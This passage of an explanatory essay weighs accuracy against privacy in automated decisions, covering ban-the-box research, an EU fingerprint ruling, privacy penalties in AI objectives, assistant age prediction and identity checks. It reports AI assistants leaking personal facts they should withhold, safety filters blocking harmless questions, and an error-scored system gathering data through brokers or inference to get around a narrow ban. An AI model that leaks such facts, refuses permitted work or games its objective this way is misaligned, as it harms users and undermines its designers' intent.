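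The right could guarantee everyone a minimum level of performance, or it could forbid systems from performing significantly worse for one group. A company could comply with a ban on unequal performance by making its product worse for the majority, so the minimum is the safer choice. Either version would increase the demand for face images and group labels. Xiang acknowledges that the right would not solve the problem of consent and wants policymakers to give clearer guidance on collecting such data ethically.

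### Asking more of people who are already watched

Cooper and Abrams object to reducing a model's errors by collecting more data from groups that governments already watch closely, because doing so adds to one injustice while reducing another.

They also doubt that a model that matches its labels is always accurate, because the labels may be wrong. American lenders used to refuse loans to Black applicants who would have repaid them, and a dataset may record such people as likely defaulters. A lender would not fulfil its duty of accuracy by collecting more data so that its model matches those labels more closely.

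One objection to refusing to collect data is that it leaves the disadvantaged group with the errors. If a lender cannot tell which applicants without a credit record would repay, asking for their rent receipts may be the only way some of them get a loan. Asking everybody for receipts would treat people equally, but it would intrude on applicants with long credit histories while hardly improving accuracy for them. Still, asking everybody might have the advantage of giving the majority a reason to resist excessive questions.

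Cooper and Abrams leave some room for this reply. They suggest that researchers first decide how much surveillance is tolerable, then look for the most accurate model within that limit. The limit might be zero, or it might allow a few highly informative facts. Cooper's earlier paper, *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020), suggests that the limit depends on the setting. Collecting extra data about disadvantaged people would almost certainly be unfair when deciding who gets a mortgage, but it might be more tolerable in healthcare.

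### When hidden facts lead to discrimination

Privacy can also cause errors. A decision-maker who cannot see a relevant fact may guess it from a person's race or sex, which economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose an employer refuses to hire anyone who has been to prison but cannot find out which applicants have. Researchers estimated in 2006 that 28% of Black men and 4% of white men in the United States would be imprisoned at some point in their lives. If 28 of 100 Black applicants had been to prison and the employer rejected all 100, the other 72 would lose the chance of a job because of what other people had done.

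In *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, Strahilevitz (2008) concludes that governments should often publish more about individuals, including their criminal records, so that employers rely less on group membership. The main evidence is a survey in which Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll asked employers about the last person they had hired for a job that did not require a degree. That person was Black at 24% of the firms that checked criminal records and 14.8% of those that did not. The difference was larger among employers who were unwilling to hire people with records, as one would expect if firms that did not check were using race to guess who had a record. But firms that check records may differ from other firms in ways the survey did not capture.

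A better test came when American states and cities began to "ban the box", forbidding employers to ask about criminal convictions on application forms. Employers can usually still check later. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect there in 2015. Most of the employers were chain shops and restaurants. The applications came in pairs, one with a name that suggested a Black applicant and one with a name that suggested a white applicant. Agan and Starr also randomly varied whether the man had a felony conviction, whether he had a high school diploma or an equivalency certificate, and whether he had a year's gap in employment.

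Before the bans, employers that asked about convictions called back 13.4% of applicants without one and 8.2% of those with one. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from a research centre on poverty, gives these callback rates for companies that removed the question:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
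| After the ban | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

White men with convictions gained the most from the ban, while Black men without convictions were worse off. Employers who could no longer see criminal records relied on an exaggerated racial stereotype instead. An equivalency certificate, which was listed on the application form, predicts a criminal record much better than race does, but it made no difference to callbacks.

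The experiment used invented applicants, so it could not show who got jobs. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, examined real employment from 2004 to 2014 using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. They compared places that had adopted a ban with places that had not yet adopted one. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. Among similar Hispanic men it fell by 2.3 points, though that estimate was less certain. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job, which suggests employers were avoiding people they thought had recently been in prison rather than Black men in general.

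### Later challenges to the employment results

In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) questioned whether the bans reduced employment. After they corrected mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen had recorded the laws, the fall in employment remained in the Current Population Survey, but they found no significant effect in the much larger American Community Survey. Doleac and Hansen had preferred the smaller survey because the larger one changed its employment questions in 2008. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why the two surveys gave different results.

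*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the period to 2019, when many more private employers were covered. Employment among young Black men without degrees fell by three to four percentage points through 2014 and rose by about two points afterwards, with no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came largely from laws that applied only to state government jobs. Kaestner and Wang consider this implausible because those laws cover too few jobs to have such a large effect. They suspect that the bans had little effect because they are hard to enforce. In the Minneapolis area, a fifth of businesses still asked about criminal records on their forms in 2016, in breach of the law.

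A study of government jobs by the economist Terry-Ann Craigie found that ban-the-box policies helped people with criminal records and found no sign of racial stereotyping, according to CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. Agan and Starr's experiment is still good evidence that some private employers rely on race when they cannot see whether an applicant has a criminal record. It is unresolved whether this reduced employment among Black men.

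Some critics would reject Strahilevitz's conclusion. Zatz, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, blames employers who stereotype, not the rule that hides the record. Zatz also thinks Strahilevitz's argument overlooks cumulative harm. Black men are more likely to have records, so an employer who excludes everyone with a record adds to a disadvantage they already have. An employer can respect both privacy and equality by not asking about convictions and not guessing from race. The two conflict only if employers break discrimination law and the state cannot stop them, which is a practical problem but a serious one for the 72 men.

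Strahilevitz attaches two conditions to the proposal. The published information must be fairly accurate, and employers who guess from group membership must greatly outnumber those who are hostile to the group, because a hostile employer can search the extra information for an excuse to reject someone. Some employers may also avoid gay men because they fear hiring someone with HIV. Publishing everyone's HIV status would remove the need to guess, but Strahilevitz calls this a bad idea because American law protects people with HIV from such discrimination. The case for disclosure therefore depends on accepting that employers should be allowed to reject people because of the hidden fact.

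People who benefit from disclosure also lose some privacy. Drug testing by employers raised the employment of low-skilled Black men by 7% to 30%, according to the economics website EconoFact, probably because men who used no drugs could prove it. But they had to give their employer a urine sample to do so.

### Treating people as individuals

The 72 men could complain that the employer judged them as members of a group and not as individuals. This complaint seems to favour collecting more data, because an employer who knew more about each man would not need to rely on the group. Philosophers disagree about whether the complaint requires collecting more data.

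Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *"We Are All Different"* (2011) that all judgments about people rely on generalisations. An employer who trusts a good reference is assuming that people with good references tend to work well. Treating someone as an individual must therefore allow the use of statistics. On this account, it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics about groups. An employer who considers only a man's race when his work history is easy to check does not treat him as an individual. The account also implies that when a relevant fact becomes easy to obtain, the employer should consider it.

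Benjamin Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) ties the idea to autonomy, a person's ability to shape their own life. On his account, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how someone has used that ability, and must not treat them as incapable of choosing differently from others like them. A lender could know an applicant's age, postcode and genome and still fail this test by ignoring twenty years of paid bills. This therefore requires fewer kinds of data, but the facts it emphasises, such as what people have done and chosen, can be among the most private.

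Both accounts ask only for evidence that is reasonably available. If a fact doesn't count as reasonably available when getting it would violate somebody's privacy, then treating people as individuals never requires intrusion. But this settles the conflict only by definition, and the mistake still harms an innocent man whom an employer rejects because of his race.

A decision-maker who predicts a private fact instead of asking for it may still have to choose between accuracy and privacy. Lauritz Munch argues in *Privacy Rights and "Naked" Statistical Evidence* (2021) that such a prediction can itself violate privacy. Using an X-ray device to read the papers in someone's safe violates their privacy, and Munch sees no necessary moral difference if a computer infers what the papers say from other data about as reliably. On this view, an employer who stops asking about convictions and buys software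 that predicts them would still be intruding if the software worked. Wrong predictions would lead the employer to reject people for convictions they do not have.

### Legal duties of accuracy

Dwork and Mulligan (2013), in *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair*, observe that giving people control over their data does not by itself ensure that companies classify them fairly. Some laws therefore impose separate duties of accuracy, but they rarely make those duties absolute.

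The American Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 has the strictest-sounding requirement. Companies that compile reports on people must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report said he might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and a jury found that it had broken the law. Comparing dates of birth, which credit bureaus routinely hold, would have ruled out many of its false matches with little or no new intrusion. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the claim to the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to a business, excluding 6,332 others who had the same kind of alert in their files.

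The same Act generally forbids these companies to report debts and other negative information more than seven years old, though it allows them to report older convictions. A record of an old unpaid debt may be accurate and may help a lender predict who will repay. Congress accepted somewhat worse predictions so that people could leave old debts behind. The Act thus requires reported information to be correct, but does not entitle lenders to all the information that would improve their decisions.

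Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lives, and developers must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Like the duty to examine data for bias, Article 15 will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. It sets no maximum error rate and does not expressly require equal rates for different groups. Data protection law still applies, so a developer cannot cite Article 15 as permission to collect whatever would make a model more accurate.

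Because these laws use words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", courts seldom have to resolve a conflict between strict duties of accuracy and privacy. Judges more often decide how much intrusion a particular gain in accuracy can justify.

### The proportionality test and fingerprints on identity cards

European courts use a proportionality test for this. A law that limits the right to privacy or data protection must leave the core of the right intact, and the court then asks four questions:

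1. Does the measure have a legitimate aim?
2. Does it help to achieve that aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure achieve the aim just as effectively?
4. Is the benefit great enough to justify the intrusion?

The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to fingerprints in March 2024, in case C-61/22. A 2019 EU regulation required national identity cards to contain a chip with the holder's facial photograph and two fingerprints. A German citizen, whom the court called RL, asked the city of Wiesbaden for a card without fingerprints. The city refused, and RL sued.

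The court accepted that preventing forged cards and identity theft was a legitimate aim, as was making the cards easier to use in other EU countries. Fingerprints help because they let an official check that the person holding a card is its owner. They do not have to work every time, because the court had held in *Schwarz*, a 2013 case about passports, that it was enough if fingerprints made officials much less likely to accept the wrong person.

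The main dispute was over less intrusive alternatives. A card could carry only a photograph, but the court noted that age, illness and surgery can change a face. The court found that storing a few measurements from each fingerprint instead of the whole image would be less effective, partly because different countries' systems might not be able to read the same measurements.

The court relied heavily on where the fingerprints would be stored when it weighed the benefit against the intrusion. They stay on a card that the holder keeps, much like the Red Cross's design for aid recipients. The authority that issues the card must delete its copy within 90 days unless another law requires it to keep the data. Only authorised staff may read the prints, and only to check the card or its holder. The regulation provides no legal basis for a central database. The court held that, with these limits, the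 requirement was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection.

RL still won on a different point, because the EU had adopted the regulation under the wrong article of its treaties and so had not used the required procedure, which needs a unanimous vote of the member states. The court declared the regulation invalid but kept it in force until the end of 2026 at the latest, to give the EU time to replace it. The member states adopted a new regulation in June 2025, which keeps the fingerprint requirement.

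The judgment shows a weakness in the question about alternatives. More data often makes a system at least slightly more accurate, so an alternative that uses less data is rarely just as effective. If the benefits office defined its aim as the lowest possible error rate, fingerprints would pass this stage even if they prevented only one more mistake a year than photographs. Only the final comparison of benefit and intrusion could then stop the office from collecting fingerprints.

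The result changes if the office aims to prevent the harm that false matches cause. A false match harms an honest applicant mainly because the clerk suspends the claim and the rent goes unpaid. The office could keep paying while the clerk checks the match, and recover the money from anyone who is claiming twice. It would lose some money to people who disappear, but the 20 minority applicants whose claims it now wrongly suspends each year could pay their rent. It also would not need to photograph 5,000 people.

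## How an AI system's goals could weigh accuracy against privacy

A system scored only on errors would get no credit if the benefits office kept paying applicants while a clerk checked each match, because the error rate would stay the same. Collecting the 5,000 photographs would also affect the score only if it prevented errors. AI alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its designers and the people it affects have reason to want, and an error rate measures only part of that.

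Scoring a system on errors alone ignores the privacy people lose when it collects more data about them. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who reasons perfectly never expects to make worse decisions by looking at more evidence, provided that gathering it has no downside. A system close to this ideal, if scored only on errors, would request the medical records of an applicant and her sister for a one-in-a-million chance that they would change its answer. Real models sometimes get worse with more data, but that is a reason to choose the data carefully, not to protect privacy. Even active fairness, which limits how many questions people answer, was tested only with every question treated as equally intrusive.

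### A price, a limit or a prohibition

Suppose another office pays benefits to 10,000 people and wrongly accuses 200 of them of fraud each year. If its model read everyone's bank statements, the office would wrongly accuse 150. If the model read only the statements of the 2,000 people for whom its predictions were least certain, the office would wrongly accuse 170.

The office could put a price on intrusion and have the system minimise

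total cost = false accusations + r × people whose statements it reads

where r is the harm of one intrusion as a fraction of the harm of one false accusation. Reading all 10,000 people's statements prevents 50 accusations and adds 10,000r to the cost. Compared with reading none, it breaks even when r is 50/10,000, or 1/200.

| Price of one intrusion (r) | Total cost, reading nobody's | Total cost, reading 2,000 people's | Total cost, reading everybody's |
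|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 200 | 210 | 350 |
| 1/100 | 200 | 190 | 250 |
| 1/200 | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 1/1,000 | 200 | 172 | 160 |

At the break-even value of r, reading 2,000 people's statements is better than reading everybody's or nobody's. An office that considered only those two extremes would miss this option. Reading the other 8,000 people's statements prevents only 20 more accusations, so it is worthwhile only if r is below 1/400.

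Alternatively, the office could set a fixed limit, such as 2,000 people a year, and have the system make as few false accusations as possible within it. This is close to what Cooper and Abrams suggest. Nobody would have to decide how many intrusions equal one false accusation, but the system would use its whole allowance even if reading the last thousand people's statements prevented only one error in ten years. The limit also stays the same if the stakes change. If the office began prosecuting the people it accused, each false accusation would do more harm, and a system that weighed intrusions against errors would read more statements. Adjusting in this way is an advantage only if the office estimates the harm honestly, and it has an interest in exaggerating.

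The third option is to prohibit the system from ever seeking bank statements, however many accusations they would prevent. The EU's AI Act has similarly banned, since February 2025, AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras. A prohibition is predictable, and nobody can get around it with an inflated estimate of the benefits. But in this example, it would leave 50 people a year facing accusations that the office could have avoided.

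All three can fail if the designer defines intrusion too narrowly. If the office counts only the statements it opens, a system could buy spending records from a data broker without lowering its score, or infer what the statements contain from facts it already has. A ban on reading statements would need to cover those routes too. Adding privacy to the score can also undermine other aims. Cresswell examines five aims for trustworthy AI, including fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a decision, and finds that, for every pair, methods for achieving one can undermine the other.

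An office could combine the three approaches by prohibiting a few kinds of data, limiting the rest, and penalizing collection within the limit. It would then have to justify three decisions instead of one, but a mistake in setting the penalty would do less damage.

### What the total leaves out

At the break-even weight for privacy, the total harm is 200 whether the office reads everybody's statements or nobody's. The two options are very different for the claimants. If the office reads no statements, 200 people face a false accusation, while reading them all lowers that to 150 but means going through the finances of 10,000 people. The total would also be the same whether the claimants had all agreed or the office had obtained the statements secretly from their banks.

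The office could ask each claimant for permission to read their statements, which would lower their yearly risk of a false accusation from 2% to 1.5% on average. Anyone who considers the intrusion less than 1/200 as bad as a false accusation should accept. But the risk would fall by an average of 1.5 percentage points for the 2,000 people the model is least certain about, and by only 0.25 points for everyone else.

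People also differ in what they have to hide. Suppose 9,900 claimants rate the harm of the data collection at 1/1,000 of an accusation, while 100 have payments to a psychiatrist or a divorce lawyer and rate it at half an accusation. The total harm is 59.9 accusations, more than the 50 that the plan would prevent, even though 99% of claimants would accept it. If those 100 could refuse without penalty, the harm would fall to 9.9 and the office would probably still prevent nearly all of the 50. Asking people can therefore reduce the overall harm as well as respect their wishes, at least if the office does not treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

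Some philosophers would object to adding up the intrusions. T. M. Scanlon argued in 1998 that small burdens on many people do not combine to outweigh a severe burden on one person. If having one's statements read is a small burden, this view favours the people facing accusations. Taken strictly, it would even let the office read 10,000 people's statements to spare one accused person, which few people would accept. The objection is also weaker if reading someone's statements without permission violates a right, because then each of the 10,000 has a complaint that does not depend on how much they suffer.

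### Contextual integrity

Penalizing privacy loss and limiting it both treat privacy as a quantity. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in her theory of contextual integrity, instead asks whether information goes where it should. She describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow respects privacy if all five fit the norms of the setting.

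A patient who tells her doctor about a miscarriage expects the doctor to tell a specialist, in confidence. If the doctor told her employer, the same fact would reach the wrong recipient. If the specialist sold it to an advertiser, that would also violate the terms on which she shared it. In the benefits example, handing over a statement to prove income is a familiar exchange, but a model that searches the same statement for signs of a hidden partner uses it on different terms.

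Existing norms can be bad, and there may be none for a new technology. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new flow of information serves the purpose of its setting, such as curing patients or supporting people without work. People can disagree about the answer, since the office could reply that catching fraud protects the benefits system. Datta and colleagues still recommend contextual integrity as a complement to mathematical definitions of privacy, partly because privacy in ordinary language depends on who is speaking to whom.

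AI assistants decide which personal facts to share whenever they write on a user's behalf. An assistant telling a landlord that the rent will be late needs the payment date but not the user's diagnosis of depression, even if it remembers both. In 2025, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested this with CIMemories, a set of invented users with more than 100 facts each. Every fact was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Leading models revealed up to 69% of the facts they should have withheld, and the models that revealed fewer often did worse on the tasks.

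The leaks also accumulated. OpenAI's GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts that were inappropriate to share after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem, because models tended to share everything or nothing. An earlier test, PrivacyLens (2024), found that models could often recognise an inappropriate disclosure when asked about it but still made it when writing an email.

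Training may work better than instructions. Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) used about 700 invented examples to train models, rewarding them for including facts a task needed and penalizing them for including facts it didn't. The models then leaked much less, including on the PrivacyLens benchmark, while doing their tasks about as well. In effect, this training penalizes intrusion by an amount that depends on the recipient and the purpose. Somebody still had to decide which facts were inappropriate to include, and people may disagree about that. These tests also measure only what an assistant passes on, so a good score would not show that it stops asking for information when it should.

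### Guessing a user's age

An assistant that knows too little about its users can also treat them wrongly. ChatGPT may give a 13-year-old answers meant for adults or restrict a 40-year-old as if she were a child. In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which users were under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model bases its prediction on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they have given. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics they talk about.

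The age prediction has mattered more since 18 August 2026, when OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI automatically moves anyone it predicts to be under 18 into this version. The teen version reduces sensitive content such as graphic violence and does not allow sexual or romantic roleplay.

Here a false negative is a minor whom the model takes for an adult, and a false positive is an adult whom it takes for a minor. OpenAI's two pages don't give a rate for either error. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that at one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT every week, according to the numbers in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI replied that its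 system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

OpenAI applies the teenage protections when it is unsure of someone's age, which catches more minors but misclassifies more adults. If ChatGPT has 900 million adult users, a false positive rate of 1% would put nine million of them in the teenage version. To regain adult access, they have to send a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country, to a company called Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that misclassified adults objected to handing over more personal details to correct the company's mistake.

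People who refuse to verify their age can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions, so they are under far less pressure than a refugee who needs a ration card. OpenAI also stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it. Adults whose accounts offer verification, which not all do, can therefore choose between one identity check and continuing analysis of their habits.

Teenagers mistaken for adults are harder to find, because few of them will complain. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026 spent many days testing accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test cannot give an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts have longer histories. But it suggests that OpenAI could identify some of them by making better use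 of what they openly tell ChatGPT, before collecting any new data.

Collecting more intimate data does not necessarily make a model's estimates more accurate. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three general AI models could judge age from recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model and the test, 2.5% to 42.5% of the answers put the child over 13. Every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18. During the study, the developer of one model replaced it with a successor that refused nearly every question about age, so a safety check built on the old model would have stopped working.

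*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes a system that looks for signs in a conversation that the user is a minor. It advises against serious automated action based on the system's output alone, and recommends human review and a way to appeal in uncertain cases. Another option is for users to prove their age without revealing their identity to the website. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) compares online checks with checks on the user's own device and with credentials. In a well-designed credential system, a body that already knows someone's date of birth issues a digital proof that they are over 18, and the website learns nothing else. This would remove most of the extra intrusion for adults who have such a credential, but not for those without identity documents.

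### Identity checks for security researchers

AI companies block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A researcher testing her employer's network asks much the same questions as a criminal would, so the filters stop her too.

Published measurements of these mistakes are rough. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model's filters passed about 8% of the tasks in a standard set of benchmarks to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The same month, a small test published on the personal website seconds0 found that the filters blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, or 36%. The filters also cover subjects such as biology, and Anthropic can adjust them at any time, so neither figure gives the current error rate for security work.

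Anthropic can reduce such errors by improving its filters or by learning more about the user, and it does both. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the factors the company considers. The filters also examine remembered facts, files and connected services, so something the user never typed can trigger a block.

Professionals who want fewer blocks can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They have to identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they meet certain security standards. They must normally also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Individuals can get only the lowest of three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government together review each organisation seeking the highest level. Persona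 holds the identity documents and selfies. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out digital driving licences and temporary paper documents, which excludes people who have no other identification.

OpenAI asks for more from individuals, who need a government identity check and a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. If the check fails, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or explain it. The company has admitted that its own technical error led it to withdraw access from some users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of success. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher reports that OpenAI turned them down although Persona had confirmed their identity, and that Anthropic had approved them at once. This is one person's account, and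 neither company's programme page gives a rejection rate, but it shows that someone can hand over a passport and still be misclassified.

Someone who gives a system their passport does so hoping to avoid an error that would affect them, unlike most of the people whose faces companies collected to train recognition software. But a passport does not show what the person intends, so it mainly helps by making misuse easier to trace and punish.

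A less intrusive form of identification can also keep innocent people from losing access. When a company builds a product on OpenAI's models, one customer's suspicious requests may lead OpenAI to suspend the whole company's access to certain models. If the company attaches a separate code to each customer's requests, OpenAI can suspend only that customer, after warnings and human review. The code does not have to contain a name. It does let OpenAI link one person's requests to each other, which intrudes on privacy somewhat, but much less than scanning everyone's face.

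### Fitting a model to one person's values

Developers usually train an assistant on the pooled preferences of many people, so it may suit nobody exactly. For example, some users want blunt medical advice while others want it delivered gently, and a devout user may want different help with a moral question than an atheist would. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues expect that adapting models to individuals would give users more useful answers and a greater sense of control, but warn of profiling, dependence, loss of privacy and models that reinforce whatever a user already believes.

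The data needed are unusually personal. For PRISM, another 2024 project led by Kirk, 1,500 people from 75 countries described their backgrounds and values. They also rated answers from 21 models in about 8,000 conversations. These people volunteered for research, whereas a commercial assistant can infer a user's religion or politics from conversations about other topics.

Group labels such as age, gender and race are a poor substitute for knowing the person. Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how individuals would judge texts, for example whether a comment was offensive. The models improved mostly by learning how each person had answered before, and learned little from the group labels. Accurate personalisation therefore probably requires a record of what someone has said and chosen, which reveals more about them than their demographic details.

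In PersonaMem, a 2025 test with simulated users, leading models picked the answer that suited the user only about half the time, even with records of up to 60 past conversations per user. Newer models may do better. No comparable figure exists for how often commercial assistants misjudge the values of real users, who may not notice when it happens.

An assistant can often ask people what they want instead of keeping a long record about them. By asking "Do you want the survival figures?", it learns one preference when it needs to know, and it can forget the answer afterwards. Asking every time would annoy people, so some will prefer an assistant that remembers. They can reasonably make that choice about their own data, but their conversations also contain facts about their friends and children, who have not agreed to it.

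### Who should set the weights

For now, developers make most of the decisions about how to weigh accuracy against privacy. OpenAI decides how confident its model must be before it treats someone as an adult, and Anthropic decides what counts as enough proof that someone works in security. Developers know their systems best, but their incentives favor collecting more data. Mistaking a teenager for an adult can lead to a lawsuit, while collecting selfies from nine million adults costs the company little. A developer that makes these decisions alone will probably give privacy too little weight.

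Users are well placed to choose between accuracy and privacy when the intrusion and the error both affect them, as with an assistant's tone, but not when the error harms someone else. A criminal would opt out of identity checks, and a 13-year-old who wants the adult version would opt out of age prediction.

Kirk and colleagues propose dividing the decision between three levels. Law would set restrictions that nobody can change, companies would add their own, and users would adjust the model within both. For privacy, a legislature could prohibit collecting a few kinds of data outright, and users could decide what an assistant remembers about them. The scheme works less well for people who never use the model, such as the 10,000 benefits claimants, who can't adjust the settings of the system that reads their bank statements.

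In the 2020 US census, affected people helped change how much weight accuracy got against privacy. The Census Bureau planned to protect people's privacy with differential privacy, which adds random numbers to the published counts. In a trial on 2010 data, this lowered the population counts of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people by an average of 34%, according to research that Datta and colleagues cite. Census counts help determine federal funding, so a small community could have lost money for a road or a school. Tribes and other data users objected, and the bureau revised its method several times. For the counts used to draw electoral districts, it settled in 2021 on an ε of 19.61, which gave more accurate numbers but a much weaker privacy guarantee than in its first trials.

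The bureau still made the final decision, but it had published trial results that people could check against what they knew about their own communities. Consultation is less useful if it shows people only a formula. Datta and colleagues report that people outside the field struggled to understand mathematical definitions of fairness, and that those who understood one common definition better tended to like it less. A benefits office could instead tell claimants that it wants to read 10,000 people's bank statements to prevent 50 false accusations a year, and that reading the statements of only 2,000 people would prevent 30.
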